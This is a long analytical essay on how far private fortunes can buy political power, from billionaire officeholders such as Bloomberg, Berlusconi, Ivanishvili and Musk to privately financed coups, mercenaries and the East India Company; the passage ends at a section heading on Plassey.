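About 29% of billionaires in autocracies have sought or held office, compared with about 5% in democracies. Krcmaric, Nelson and Roberts think the motives differ. In a democracy, a billionaire who wants a policy can fund candidates, own newspapers or befriend politicians, often out of sight. Writing for the London School of Economics, they give the example of the property developer Harlan Crow, who paid for lavish trips by the Supreme Court justice Clarence Thomas. The public learned of the trips only through a ProPublica investigation in 2023.

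In an autocracy, the same billionaire has more to fear. Courts may not protect property, and politicians' promises are less reliable where elections are unfair and no independent press reports a broken one. In the example above, the politician would keep the bargain four times in ten instead of nine. A study by Gehlbach, Sonin and Zhuravskaya of businesspeople who ran in Russian regional elections, which Krcmaric and colleagues discuss, suggests that such weak institutions lead the rich to run for office themselves.

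Holding office can also signal loyalty. A Russian billionaire who joins the ruling party in parliament lowers the risk that the state will confiscate his assets, as it did those of Mikhail Khodorkovsky, once the country's richest man. In China, a seat in the national legislature or its advisory counterpart shows that the Communist Party approves of the holder and brings contact with the officials who control access to capital. The delegates mostly approve what party leaders have already decided.

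Krcmaric and colleagues infer these motives from country studies and from the pattern in their data, so other explanations remain possible. The Chinese Communist Party, for example, may recruit rich people so that it can watch them. But the party changes of Russia's billionaire politicians fit the loyalty account well. In the first decade after the Soviet Union fell, these politicians belonged to parties to the left of the country's median party. They later gathered in United Russia, Vladimir Putin's party, which is on the right. It would be surprising if so many had moved to the party in power because their economic views had changed.

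The share of billionaires who hold office is a poor measure of how much political power wealth can buy. China has the highest share of any country with many billionaires, but its billionaire delegates have very little formal power, and their seats serve more to protect them than to give them control.

The wish to protect a fortune exists in democracies too. Good Authority's article pointed out that the billionaires Donald Trump chose for his second administration had much at stake in tax cuts, regulation and tariff exemptions. It left open why they had accepted, though Berlusconi's motives are easier to trace.

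### Bloomberg's money and Berlusconi's television

Michael Bloomberg, who made his fortune selling financial data, won three terms as mayor of New York and spent more than $250 million of his own money on the three campaigns. In November 2019 he entered the race for the Democratic presidential nomination. He spent about $1 billion in just over three months, more than any previous candidate had spent on a primary campaign, and won only the territory of American Samoa. He withdrew the day after the main round of primaries in March 2020. Tom Steyer, a hedge-fund billionaire in the same race, spent more than $300 million and won no delegates.

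Advertising tends to work better in primaries than in general elections, and for a while Bloomberg's worked. He had skipped the first four states, yet by mid-February he was among the leaders in national polls. Then he performed badly in his first televised debate, where Elizabeth Warren attacked his record. Joe Biden won South Carolina ten days later, and two of his rivals dropped out and endorsed him. Biden then won states where he had barely advertised. Bloomberg could buy name recognition nationwide, but Biden had decades of ties to the party's politicians and to Black voters in the South.

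The $1 billion was less than 2% of Bloomberg's fortune. He could have spent several times as much, but it probably would not have helped, because nearly every Democratic voter had already seen his advertisements.

Unlike Bloomberg, Berlusconi started out owning his country's three largest commercial television channels, which he had partly thanks to politicians. In 1984, magistrates in several cities stopped his channels from broadcasting nationally. Prime Minister Bettino Craxi, a friend, issued a decree that put them back on the air. By 1993, bribery investigations had destroyed Craxi's Socialist Party and most of the other old governing parties. Berlusconi had lost his protectors, and a left-wing government might have broken up his television business.

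Silvio Berlusconi announced his entry into politics in January 1994, in a recorded message broadcast on his own television channels. Managers from his advertising company recruited candidates and organised local clubs for a new party, Forza Italia. Two months later the party won 21% of the vote, more than any other, and Berlusconi became prime minister at the head of a coalition. He held the post for about nine years in all, over three periods.

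Television helped Berlusconi, but so did the collapse of the parties that millions of voters used to support. Forza Italia could fill the gap they left. There was no equivalent gap in the Democratic primary of 2020. Berlusconi also needed allies. He made one electoral pact with the Northern League in the north and another with the post-fascist right in the south, because the two refused to work with each other. His money could not hold the coalition together. The League left in December 1994, and his government fell after seven months in office.

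Berlusconi's power also had limits. He resigned in 2011, when he had lost his majority and investors were demanding ever higher interest on Italian debt. In 2013 Italy's highest court upheld his conviction for tax fraud, and the Senate expelled him. Unlike a donor, though, he had his own party, which survived these defeats and his death in 2023. The Czech billionaire Andrej Babiš took a similar route, funding a new party with his own money and becoming prime minister.

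### Ivanishvili and the Georgian state

Bidzina Ivanishvili is the strongest modern case of a private fortune becoming lasting national power. He made his money in Russian banking and metals in the 1990s, then returned to Georgia, a country of fewer than four million people. In 2012 Forbes put his wealth at $6.4 billion, when Georgia's GDP was about $16 billion. His fortune therefore equalled 40% of a year's GDP, which compares a stock with a flow but shows how far he could outspend his rivals. A fortune equal to the same share of US GDP would be about $12 trillion, more than a dozen times Elon Musk's.

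Ivanishvili announced in October 2011 that he would challenge President Mikheil Saakashvili's party. Within days, the government revoked his Georgian citizenship on the grounds that he had also become a French citizen. It later fined him tens of millions of dollars under new campaign finance rules. He used his money to bring six quarrelling opposition parties into one coalition, Georgian Dream, and his family opened a television channel.

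An August 2012 poll put the ruling party well ahead, although many respondents would not say how they planned to vote. Less than two weeks before the election, television channels showed videos of guards abusing prisoners, and crowds protested. On 1 October, Georgian Dream won about 55% of the vote to the ruling party's 40%. Saakashvili conceded defeat, and Ivanishvili became prime minister.

How much the money contributed to this is unclear. The government might have lost over the scandal anyway, but the opposition had been too poor and divided to benefit from earlier ones. A previous attempt suggests that wealth alone was not enough. Badri Patarkatsishvili, then the richest man in Georgia, had founded a popular television channel and backed protests against Saakashvili in 2007. Riot police raided the channel, and prosecutors accused him of plotting a coup. He ran for president in January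 2008 and won about 7% of the vote.

#### Control without a government post

Ivanishvili resigned as prime minister in November 2013, after a year, and has held no government post since. Five people have succeeded him. The first, Irakli Garibashvili, had spent most of his career in Ivanishvili's businesses, and the second, Giorgi Kvirikashvili, had run Ivanishvili's bank. Kvirikashvili resigned in 2018 after disagreements with Ivanishvili, who had just returned as chairman of the party he founded. Garibashvili served twice and is now in prison for money laundering, according to УНН's *Засудженого експрем'єра Грузії Гарібашвілі госпіталізували з в'язниці через проблеми з нирками* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

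The government openly acknowledges his importance. In November 2026 the prime minister, Irakli Kobakhidze, said that Ivanishvili plays a very important part in Georgian politics as the founder and honorary chairman of the ruling party, according to Geotimes' *ირაკლი კობახიძე* (2026). Israel's ambassador also treated Ivanishvili as a political figure, meeting him the same month to discuss world politics, according to Sputnik Грузия's *Многовековая дружба и мировая геополитика* (2026), a report from a Russian state outlet.

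Transparency International Georgia's *37 arguments* (2026) holds Ivanishvili and his party jointly responsible for turning Georgia away from the West in November 2024, when Kobakhidze suspended talks on joining the European Union. The United States imposed sanctions on Ivanishvili a month later. Nobody outside his circle can document which decisions he makes himself, but the turnover of prime ministers is hard to explain if he makes none.

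#### What a small, weak state contributed

Ivanishvili could afford to buy political power in Georgia because the country is small. Georgian Dream won in 2012 with about 1.2 million votes, fewer than a candidate needs to become governor of a mid-sized American state. No other Georgian could match his spending, whereas Musk and Bloomberg faced opponents who also had billionaire backers.

The state had also depended on Ivanishvili before he entered politics. In the years after Saakashvili took power in 2003, Ivanishvili paid for salaries and equipment that the government could not afford. Zaal Anjaparidze, a commentator who defends him, described this in Geotimes' *ზაალ ანჯაფარიძე* (2026) as charity for people the state could not reach. Anjaparidze was answering the opposition politician Nika Gvaramia, who agrees that Ivanishvili paid but accuses him of profiting from it.

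By 2012, however, Georgia had a working police force and tax service, which Saakashvili had built and which had both put pressure on Ivanishvili. The state's important weakness was that courts, prosecutors and officials tended to follow whoever ran the government. A single election victory therefore brought control of most of the institutions that might have resisted the winner, whereas Berlusconi won elections in Italy and still lost in court.

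Ivanishvili has kept power after he no longer needed to pay for it because, since 2012, his party has controlled the state's police, budget and appointments, which do more to keep it in power than his fortune does. He also benefited from Saakashvili's willingness to accept defeat while he still commanded the army and police, which Ivanishvili could not buy. Had Saakashvili refused to leave, Ivanishvili would have had to contend with armed force, despite his $6.4 billion fortune.

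### Musk's borrowed authority

Musk cannot follow Trump into the presidency, because the US Constitution reserves that office for natural-born citizens and he comes from South Africa. He could gain executive power only through someone else. In 2024 he spent about $290 million to help elect Trump and other Republicans, according to *Jaw-Dropping Scale of Musk’s Election Failure Revealed* (Porter, 2026). He also appeared at Trump's rallies and promoted him on X, the social network Musk owns. Trump won and put Musk in charge of a new Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) to cut federal spending.

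Musk's money was probably necessary for him to get a government post, but not sufficient. Timothy Mellon, the next-largest donor of 2024, gave close to $200 million and took no post. Musk also offered a reputation for cutting costs and a willingness to do a job that would make enemies.

DOGE teams moved into federal agencies in early 2025, cancelled contracts, pushed out staff and helped to close the US Agency for International Development. Musk had much less legal authority than these actions suggest. In February, Joshua Fisher, a White House official, swore in a court filing that Musk had "no actual or formal authority to make government decisions himself", Fortune (2025) reported. Officially, Musk was a presidential adviser, not a DOGE employee. His status as a special government employee also limited him to 130 days' work a year. HuffPost's *Trump Ally Elon Musk Is Not Actually In Charge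 Of DOGE* noted that Fisher's account conflicted with Trump's statements that Musk led DOGE.

The White House had a reason to play down Musk's role, because the states suing it argued that nobody could wield so much power without the Senate's approval. But later events supported Fisher's main point. In March, after cabinet members complained, Trump told them that they, not Musk, would decide staff cuts in their departments. Musk left at the end of May. Trump then withdrew the nomination of Jared Isaacman, an ally of Musk's, to run NASA, though he nominated him again that autumn. In November 2025 the government's head of personnel said DOGE no longer existed as a central body.

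The break became public over the Republican tax and spending bill, which Musk attacked as he left. On 5 June Trump threatened to cancel the government contracts of Musk's companies, and Tesla's shares lost about $150 billion in value that day, some 500 times what Musk had spent on the election. The bill became law a month later. Musk then announced a third party, the America Party, but soon dropped the idea. A party that comes second everywhere wins no seats in American elections, and neither large party had collapsed as Italy's main parties had in 1993.

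#### Whose displeasure matters

Musk's authority in 2025 was delegated. Officials obeyed him because they believed he spoke for the president. When the president became displeased, Musk lost that authority, although he was as rich as before. Other rich people in politics have depended on different patrons, and some have had no patron.

| Person | Position | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Musk in 2025 | Presidential adviser | The president, at any time |
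| A billionaire in China's legislature | Delegate | The Communist Party |
| Berlusconi | Prime minister | His coalition partners, or voters |
| Bloomberg | Mayor of New York | Voters, every four years |
| Ivanishvili since 2013 | Founder of the ruling party | Voters, or a revolt inside the party |

A cabinet secretary has a slightly stronger position than Musk had, with powers set out in law, but the president can still dismiss a secretary without giving a reason. Ivanishvili is the only person in the table whose subordinates hold the formal posts. Georgia's prime ministers appear to depend on his approval much as Musk depended on Trump's.

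Delegated authority can still have lasting effects. The aid agency did not reopen when Musk left, and many of the staff did not come back. But he could no longer reverse, extend or defend what he had done.

#### After the break

Musk's money helped him regain influence, though not authority. By July 2026 he was supporting the Republicans again and had approved $100 million to $120 million for a campaign to turn out the party's voters in at least eight states, according to Schleifer's *Musk Plans to Spend at Least $100 Million to Help Republicans* (2026). ABC News' *Elon Musk quietly becomes biggest known donor in midterm contests* (2026) reported that Trump gave him the National Medal of Science in October. The medal carries no power over any official. His money also did not make him welcome everywhere. Republican candidates wanted "his money but not him", in the words of The Week's *Musk*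 (2026).

Filings from December raised Musk's midterm total to $486 million by Bloomberg's count, which Political Wire's *Elon Musk Gave Record $486 Million to Super PACs* (2026) quotes, or $515 million by CNBC's, which Porter uses. Two tallies from around election day already differed by the same amount, at about $445 million and $474 million, and adding the $41 million he gave in the final weeks produces the new totals. Of the 106 candidates he backed, 44 lost, including the one he had spent most on. Musk said afterwards that he felt "pretty foolish" and that American elections "are not just about money", according to ABC News' *Musk regrets nearly $500 million midterm elections spending, says he’s not MAGA* (2026).

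Elon Musk's ties to the president may now become a liability. Democrats take over both chambers of Congress in January 2027 and plan to investigate his companies and his work at DOGE, according to Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk's $445 million political gamble backfires as Democrats win big* (2026). Those companies do billions of dollars of business with the federal government, and he holds no office that would protect him.

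## Hired soldiers and privately financed coups

A rich person would need their own armed force to hold power that no patron could withdraw, the way Trump withdrew Musk's. Several have tried to hire one, and the best-known attempts mostly failed.

### Why force is harder to buy than goods

Unlike a factory owner whose steel never arrives, someone who pays soldiers to stage a coup can't sue if they fail to act, because no court will enforce a contract to commit treason. The soldiers are also armed, and the person who hired them may not be.

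Hired soldiers can raise their price on the eve of a battle, when their employer has no time to replace them, or go over to an enemy who offers more. A hired commander who captures a city can keep it for himself. In *The Prince*, Machiavelli recalls that Carthage's mercenaries turned on the city after its first war with Rome, and that Philip of Macedon took away the Thebans' liberty after they made him their captain and he won their war. He concludes that a capable hired captain will pursue his own ambitions and an incapable one will lose the war.

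The soldiers have reason to distrust their employer too. Once he is in power, he needs them less, and he knows that they will overthrow a government for money. If they insist on being paid in advance, they can leave with the money without carrying out the coup.

Governments have handled these problems better. Mercenaries fought in most European wars before the nineteenth century, and many served reliably. A government with tax revenue can pay its soldiers every month, so deserters lose future wages, and it can also punish them. A coup is closer to a single transaction between people who may never deal with each other again.

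Modern military contractors also do best when a state is the customer. In 1995 the government of Sierra Leone hired Executive Outcomes, a company of former South African soldiers, to fight rebels nearing the capital. A few hundred of its men, with helicopters and local allies, drove the rebels back within months. The company could work openly because a recognised government had invited it. It left in early 1997 under a peace agreement, and that May Sierra Leone's own soldiers overthrew the president.

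### One soldier's choice

Suppose a plotter promises a soldier a reward, w, if a coup succeeds. The soldier thinks the chance of success is p. If the coup fails, he suffers a loss, L, which puts a money value on prison or death as well as a ruined career. Joining is worth

p × w − (1 − p) × L

and he joins if this exceeds the value of staying out. With staying out worth zero, the smallest reward that would tempt him is

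w = L × (1 − p) / p

The table sets L at $1 million.

| Chance of success | Reward needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | $19 million |
| 20% | $4 million |
| 40% | $1.5 million |
| 60% | about $0.67 million |
| 90% | about $0.11 million |

To recruit 1,000 such soldiers, a plotter would have to promise them $19 billion if they thought the chance of success was 5%, but only about $670 million, or 96% less, if they thought it was 60%.

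Each soldier's estimate of the coup's chance of success depends on how many others he expects to join. At a reward of $2 million, he joins if he puts that chance above one in three. If everyone expects the coup to fail and puts the chance at 5%, nobody joins and it fails. If everyone expects the others to join and puts the chance at 60%, they all join and it will probably succeed. Doubling the reward to $4 million lowers the threshold to 20%, but soldiers who put the chance at 5% still don't join.

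The soldier also has to believe that the plotter will pay. If he thinks there is only a 50% chance of that, the reward he needs doubles, to $38 million for a coup with a 5% chance of success. And anyone the plotter approaches can sell the secret to the government. If each recruit has a 1% chance of informing, a plot with 70 recruits stays secret about half the time, and one with 1,000 almost never does.

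The calculation doesn't account for some soldiers refusing at any price. It also omits the risk that the plotters will win and punish those who stood aside, and the bonuses and promotions a government can use to make loyalty more attractive. It applies only to people who decide whether to obey, so it would not cover automated forces.

### What decides whether a coup succeeds

In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person has reason to do what others are doing (Good Authority, *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). Other researchers had tended to treat a coup as a battle, which the stronger side wins, or as a kind of election, which the more popular side wins. Singh tested these ideas on 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. About half of all coup attempts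 fail.

Most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took, according to Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*. They tried to side with the likely winner, out of self-interest and responsibility for their men. The likely winner is hard to identify from inside a barracks, and The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* stresses how dangerous a wrong guess can be.

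Plotters try to seize the main broadcasting station. On Singh's account, they should use it to announce that they have already won, and spend little time explaining why they deserve to win. Coups led by senior generals succeed more often than those led by junior officers, because generals have the connections to shape what other officers believe. In Moscow in 1991, the plotters had more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters. But Yeltsin's side persuaded people that soldiers were deserting the plotters, who lost confidence and called off their attack on the parliament.

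A billionaire with no military rank starts with none of a general's advantages. A very large offer may even deter soldiers, since it suggests the plotter has few other supporters.

Orbach, a military historian, accepts much of the theory but thinks Singh underrates belief and civilian authority. In July 1944, the German officers plotting against Hitler assumed that soldiers would not follow them while he was alive. Once it was clear he had survived their bomb, their claims that the whole army supported them no longer sounded credible. In Tokyo in February 1936, some undecided officers seemed ready to join a revolt until the emperor ordered the army to suppress it. Turkish rebels occupied a major television station in 2016 and broadcast to the nation, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone, and crowds surrounded the rebels' tanks. Orbach also notes that seven of Singh's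 eight detailed cases come from Ghana.

These objections make a private buyer's position worse, because an outsider lacks the recognised right to command that Weber saw as one basis of obedience.

### The Roman throne for sale

In March 193 the Praetorian Guard, the Roman emperor's bodyguard, murdered the emperor Pertinax. Pertinax's father-in-law, Sulpicianus, went to the guards' camp to ask for the throne, and Didius Julianus, a rich senator, made rival offers from outside the wall. Soldiers carried each man's bid to the other, according to the Roman historian Cassius Dio, quoted in Executed Today. When Sulpicianus's bid reached 20,000 sesterces per soldier, Julianus offered 25,000 and won, according to Meckler's *Didius Julianus*. The historian Barthold Niebuhr doubted that a real auction took place, but the biographical entry at Perseids defends the story because Dio was in Rome at the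 time.

The guards had concerns besides money. They had just killed Sulpicianus's son-in-law, and Julianus warned them not to choose an emperor who would avenge him, according to the ancient biography in ToposText's *Scriptores Historia Augusta, Didius Julianus* (1921).

Ancient writers disagree about whether Julianus kept his promise. In the biography, he paid each guard 30,000 sesterces, more than he had offered. In another account, he had exaggerated his wealth and the guards felt cheated. Either way, they did little for him when Septimius Severus, a general on the Danube, declared himself emperor and marched on Rome. Severus had "an army devoted to himself", according to the biography, while the guards had grown so idle that they paid substitutes to do their duties.

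As Severus approached, the guards agreed to follow his orders. The Senate sentenced Julianus to death, and a soldier killed him in the palace after a reign of 66 days. Julianus had bought the only large force in the capital, but the empire's main armies were on the frontiers. Severus then disarmed and dismissed the guards who had sold the throne and replaced them with his own men.

### Commanders with armies of their own

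Francesco Sforza was a *condottiere*, a captain who led his own troops and hired them out to Italian states. In 1441 he married Bianca Maria, the illegitimate daughter of the Duke of Milan (Italian Renaissance Learning Resources, *Sforza, Francesco I*). When the duke died in 1447, the Milanese set up a republic and hired Sforza to fight Venice. He defeated the Venetians at Caravaggio in 1448, then allied with them against Milan. He blockaded the city until hungry citizens rose against the republic's leaders, and in 1450 he became duke.

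The Milanese had paid for much of the campaign that gave Sforza their city. He could turn on them because he didn't depend on them alone. According to EBSCO's *Venetian-Milanese Wars*, his wife's dowry included the city of Cremona. The marriage also gave him a claim to the duchy. Many of his men had served under him for years and looked to him, not Milan, for future pay. He ruled until his death in 1466. Because he was a soldier, his success is little evidence of whether a rich civilian could gain a state.

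Albrecht von Wallenstein, a Bohemian nobleman, had a much larger army and lost it within weeks. In 1625, during the Thirty Years' War, he offered to raise troops for Emperor Ferdinand II, who could not afford them. Wallenstein and his colonels advanced the money, much of it borrowed, and recovered it by charging the towns and territories they occupied. At its peak the army had more than 100,000 men. Ferdinand dismissed him in 1630 but recalled him after Swedish victories.

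By January 1634 Wallenstein was negotiating with Emperor Ferdinand's enemies. Nearly fifty of his officers signed a promise to stand by him. Ferdinand secretly released them from their duty to obey Wallenstein, and most of the senior generals sided with the emperor. Wallenstein fled with a small force to the town of Eger, where some of his Scottish and Irish officers killed him on 25 February.

Money helps to explain both the promise and the desertion. The colonels had invested in their regiments and expected Wallenstein to get their money back, so they wanted him to keep his command. But if the emperor declared him a traitor, officers who stayed with him could lose their investment and be executed. Ferdinand could also confiscate Wallenstein's estates, and he used them to reward the officers who had abandoned or killed him.

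### Magnates who tried to replace foreign governments

Cecil Rhodes had political power as well as wealth when he tried to overthrow the government of the Transvaal, a gold-rich Boer republic in southern Africa. He dominated the diamond trade, was prime minister of the neighbouring Cape Colony and ran the British South Africa Company, which had its own police. He and another mining magnate, Alfred Beit, financed a plan for foreign residents of Johannesburg to revolt. Leander Starr Jameson, one of the company's administrators, would then ride in to support them with about 500 men, most of them company police.

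The Johannesburg leaders quarrelled about their aims and asked Jameson to wait. He invaded anyway on 29 December 1895, perhaps hoping to force them to act. They sent him no useful help, Boer fighters surrounded his column, and he surrendered on 2 January. Rhodes had to resign as prime minister. The plan failed because the two groups could not coordinate, since each would have been much safer if the other had moved first. The Transvaal was also a strong target, and Britain used more than 400,000 troops to conquer it in the war of 1899 to 1902.

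#### Zemurray's revolution in Honduras

Samuel Zemurray, an American banana grower, targeted a weaker government, that of President Miguel Dávila of Honduras. In 1910 Dávila was negotiating a loan from New York bankers. To secure the loan, American officials would have taken control of Honduran customs, which threatened Zemurray's duty-free imports, according to the encyclopedia entry *Cuyamel Fruit Company*. *A dispatch from the banana wars* (Sen, 2024) adds that he was building a railway to carry his fruit and did not want to pay duty on the materials.

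Zemurray backed Manuel Bonilla, a former president in exile. *The ousting of the president of Honduras, 1911* (Kinzer, 2016) describes how Zemurray hired the mercenary Lee Christmas, arranged to buy a surplus navy ship called the *Hornet*, and supplied rifles. The expedition left the American coast in December 1910. It took the island of Roatán after the garrison fired one shot, then the port of Trujillo. On 25 January the rebels won a hard battle outside La Ceiba, the main town on the north coast.

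Sen, retelling an account from a 1933 issue of *Fortune*, says the capital then fell without a fight, but American diplomatic records describe a negotiated end to the war. The US State Department's *Extract from the minutes of the peace conference held at Puerto Cortes* (1911) shows that delegates from both sides met from 21 February on an American warship, with the US commissioner Thomas Dawson presiding. At the delegates' request, Dawson named his preferred candidate for provisional president, Francisco Bertrand. Bonilla won the election that followed and took office in February 1912.

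The United States both hindered and helped Zemurray. It wanted the bankers' loan that he opposed, and its navy seized the *Hornet* for breaking neutrality laws. But an American captain declared La Ceiba off limits to fighting, so the garrison could not defend its positions in the town. Washington later forbade all fighting, which prevented Dávila from using his army. Kinzer concludes that this order, rather than Christmas's men, defeated Dávila. Dawson told the conference that his government favoured neither side, but according to Kinzer, officials in Washington had already decided that they would be better off with Bonilla.

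Bonilla gave Zemurray 20,000 hectares of banana land and a permit to import whatever his businesses needed duty-free. He also let Zemurray raise a $500,000 loan in the name of Honduras to recover what he claimed to have spent on the revolution, leaving the country to repay it. The peace agreement had already committed the new government to pay the revolution's debts. Zemurray therefore had a written promise of repayment, made in front of a great power, which people who finance coups almost never get.

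American prosecutors had indicted Bonilla for his part in the expedition. According to the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the American Minister* (1911), the US president had that indictment dropped, but the charges against American participants were to stand. Kinzer reports that the prosecutor soon dropped the case against Christmas as well.

Zemurray gained valuable concessions and great influence, but he did not rule Honduras. Bonilla died in 1913, little more than a year after taking office. Revolutionary plots continued for the rest of the decade, along with rumours that one banana company or another was backing each faction, according to Country Studies.

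#### The plot against Equatorial Guinea

The 2004 plot against Equatorial Guinea, a small country with large oil reserves, broadly resembled Zemurray's. Its organisers hired a small foreign force to put an exiled politician, Severo Moto, in power. The alleged leader was Simon Mann, a former British officer who had worked with Executive Outcomes.

In *President of the State of Equatorial Guinea & Ors v Logo Ltd* (2005), the English judge Davis set out the government's allegations without ruling on whether they were true. The government alleged that the attackers were about 70 former South African special forces soldiers, with an advance party of some 20 more, and that their weapons were to include 61 rifles, 20 light machine guns and two mortars. Moto had allegedly promised Mann a large sum from the state's funds, a well-paid job and immunity from prosecution. Mann would have had no way to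 enforce these promises once Moto was president.

Zimbabwean authorities arrested Mann and others at Harare airport on 7 March 2004, before the attack could begin, and police in Equatorial Guinea arrested members of the advance party the next day (Bingham and Hoffmann, 2006, *Equatorial Guinea v. Bank of Scotland International & Ors*). The cargo plane at Harare had 64 suspected mercenaries on board, according to South African History Online's *Attempted coup in Equatorial Guinea sees fifteen arrested*. Equatorial Guinea's government later claimed the cost of meetings in Angola on 5 and 6 March as part of its response to the plot, so it evidently knew about the danger before the arrests. The plot involved around 90 recruits, as well as pilots, arms dealers and investors, so many people could have given it away.

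Equatorial Guinea went to court in Guernsey to find out from bank records who had financed the plot. Two companies linked to Mann denied any involvement. Business Day (2005) reported that Mark Thatcher, the son of the former British prime minister, made a plea bargain in South Africa and agreed to help investigators. Mann later admitted his part in the plot at a trial in Equatorial Guinea, whose president pardoned him in 2009.

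The government also sued the alleged plotters in London for its losses. The Court of Appeal ruled in *Mbasogo, President of the State of Equatorial Guinea and Another v Logo* (2006) that English courts could not hear the claim, because it rested on a foreign state's sovereign powers. Courts will not help a plotter recover money from mercenaries either.

### Private forces on a government's side

A government may let a rich person raise troops when its own army is weak. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, Ukraine's interim leaders made the banker Ihor Kolomoisky governor of Dnipropetrovsk, a region next to the fighting in the east. He helped pay for volunteer battalions, including Dnipro-1, and reportedly spent about $10 million within a few months. The battalions helped keep the pro-Russian revolt out of his region.

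In March 2015 parliament changed the rules on shareholder meetings, which threatened Kolomoisky's control of Ukrnafta, a mostly state-owned oil company in which he held a stake. Armed men appeared at its headquarters in Kyiv. President Petro Poroshenko said that no governor would have a "pocket army" and removed him within days. The battalions did not fight to keep him in office.

Most of the volunteers had joined to defend Ukraine, and their units were legally part of the interior or defence ministry. Kolomoisky had bought equipment and gained goodwill with his money, but he could not make the men fight their own government. The state nationalised his bank in 2016 and arrested him on suspicion of fraud in 2023.

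#### Who paid for Wagner

Yevgeny Prigozhin's Wagner Group looked much more like a private army. It fought for Russia in Ukraine and Syria and worked for several African governments. But most of its known funding came from the Russian state. Vladimir Putin said so on 27 June 2023, three days after Wagner's mutiny ended, according to Interfax's *Wagner Group fully funded from Russian budget*. Between May 2022 and May 2023 the state paid 70.4 billion roubles for wages and 15.9 billion for bonuses, together about $1 billion. Putin also mentioned 110.2 billion roubles for insurance, which would bring the total to around $2.3 billion.

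Prigozhin's other income depended on the state too. His company Concord earned another 80 billion roubles from catering contracts, according to The Moscow Times' *Putin reveals Russia paid 1bln to Wagner Group in past year* (2023).

After the mutiny, Putin had an obvious motive to stress the state's share of Wagner's funding. *Putin Admits to Funding the Wagner Group* (Lieber Institute, 2023) points out that he had spent years denying any link between Wagner and the state. His figures also leave out Wagner's earnings abroad, including from gold mining in Africa. Even so, wages and bonuses alone came to more than $80 million a month, which Prigozhin would have struggled to pay for long without the Defence Ministry.

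Wagner mutinied after the defence ministry ordered volunteer fighters in June 2023 to sign contracts with it by 1 July, which would have ended Prigozhin's control of his men. On 24 June Wagner occupied the military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don and sent a column towards Moscow. Its fighters shot down several Russian aircraft but met little resistance on the ground. Many officers may have been waiting to see who would win. But no large army unit joined Prigozhin, and he called off the advance the same day under a deal that the president of Belarus helped arrange.

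Vatican News (2023) reported that Putin then said Wagner would shut down and its fighters could sign with the Defence Ministry. They could therefore remain soldiers without Prigozhin, whose military power depended on them. Prigozhin died in a plane crash two months later.

### What the successes had in common

Control by force came easily only to people who already had some of what money could not buy.

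| Case | Who paid for the force | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Julianus, 193 | Julianus | Emperor for 66 days, until a general arrived with an army |
| Sforza, 1450 | Milan, until he turned on it | Duke of Milan until his death |
| Wallenstein, 1634 | Wallenstein and his colonels, then occupied territories | His own officers killed him |
| Jameson Raid, 1895–96 | Rhodes, Beit and the chartered company | Surrender after five days |
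| Honduras, 1911 | Zemurray, whom Honduras repaid | His ally became president and gave him land |
| Equatorial Guinea, 2004 | Private backers, not all of them known | Arrests before the attack |
| Kolomoisky, 2014–15 | Kolomoisky and the Ukrainian state | He lost his post and the state kept the battalions |
| Wagner, 2023 | Mainly the Russian state | The mutiny collapsed within a day |

Sforza and Zemurray made the most lasting gains, but only Sforza came to rule. He had experienced troops who followed him personally, and they were the main army of the new republic he targeted. Zemurray had no following of his own, but Bonilla did. The peace agreement lists revolutionary forces in the inland departments of Yoro and Olancho as well as on the north coast, so the men on the *Hornet* were only part of a wider revolt. The United States also let that revolt go far enough to bring down the president.

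None of these advantages was enough alone. Wallenstein had a large army that had followed him for years, Equatorial Guinea was a small country with an unpopular ruler, and Wagner had had the state's support for almost a decade. A government's tolerance is especially fragile because it tends to end once the owner of a private force uses that force against the government.

Money could still decide the outcome when the other conditions were met. In the spring of 1910 Bonilla wrote to a friend that he would not take up arms without the help of "El Amigo", meaning Zemurray. About $500,000 therefore bought a lot of political control in Honduras, while the far richer Rhodes got almost nothing for his money in the Transvaal. The East India Company, with its army of Indian soldiers known as sepoys, found opportunities like Zemurray's on a much larger scale.

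## How the East India Company came to rule and lost its rule

The East India Company went further than any of these plotters because it came to tax and govern the land its soldiers took. It began in 1600 as a group of London merchants. By the mid-1850s it governed two-thirds of the Indian subcontinent, according to the National Army Museum's *Armies of the East India Company*. But trading profits paid for only the early steps, and the British state helped at almost every stage.

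### A charter, forts and the king's ships

The Company was a *company-state*, a trading company whose charter also gave it powers to wage war, make treaties and govern. Elizabeth I's charter of 1600 gave it a monopoly of English trade east of the Cape of Good Hope. Charles II's charter of 1661 spelled out its right to fortify its settlements and make war and peace with non-Christian rulers. Its soldiers therefore fought with their own government's permission, which Jameson's raiders lacked. But the state could take the Company's privileges back. According to the Company's petition of 1813, in Hansard, a law let the state end the monopoly on three years' notice at any time after September 1711, once it had repaid what it owed the Company.

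The Company then acquired fortified ports. In *The Corporation That Changed the World*, Robins (2012) writes that it established a fort at Madras in 1639, received Bombay from the Crown in 1668 and set up a base at Calcutta in 1690. Their walls protected the Company's warehouses and attracted Indian merchants who wanted a safe place to do business.

Money, ships, forts and a charter were not enough for conquest. In 1686 Josiah Child, who ran the Company, went to war with the Mughal Empire, which ruled most of India. The Company lost, begged the emperor's pardon and paid a fine.

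Seventy years later the Company faced much weaker opponents. After Emperor Aurangzeb died in 1707, provincial governors became effectively independent and military commanders set up their own states. Britain and France also brought their rivalry to India, along with new ways of fighting. In 1746, on the Adyar river near Madras, 700 French-trained sepoys repelled more than 10,000 Mughal cavalry. In *Seths Underwrote The Company Raj*, a summary of his book *The Anarchy* in Outlook India, the historian William Dalrymple treats the battle as a turning point. The English Company soon trained its own sepoys.

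The British state supported the Company with regular troops and warships. The first Crown regiment reached India in 1753, and the Company usually paid for the units that the Crown lent it. After Siraj ud-Daula, the nawab (ruler) of Bengal, captured Calcutta in 1756, a Royal Navy squadron carried Robert Clive and his troops from Madras to retake the city. Zemurray had no such naval support and had to hope that the US Navy would not stop his revolution.

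### The bankers' coup at Plassey

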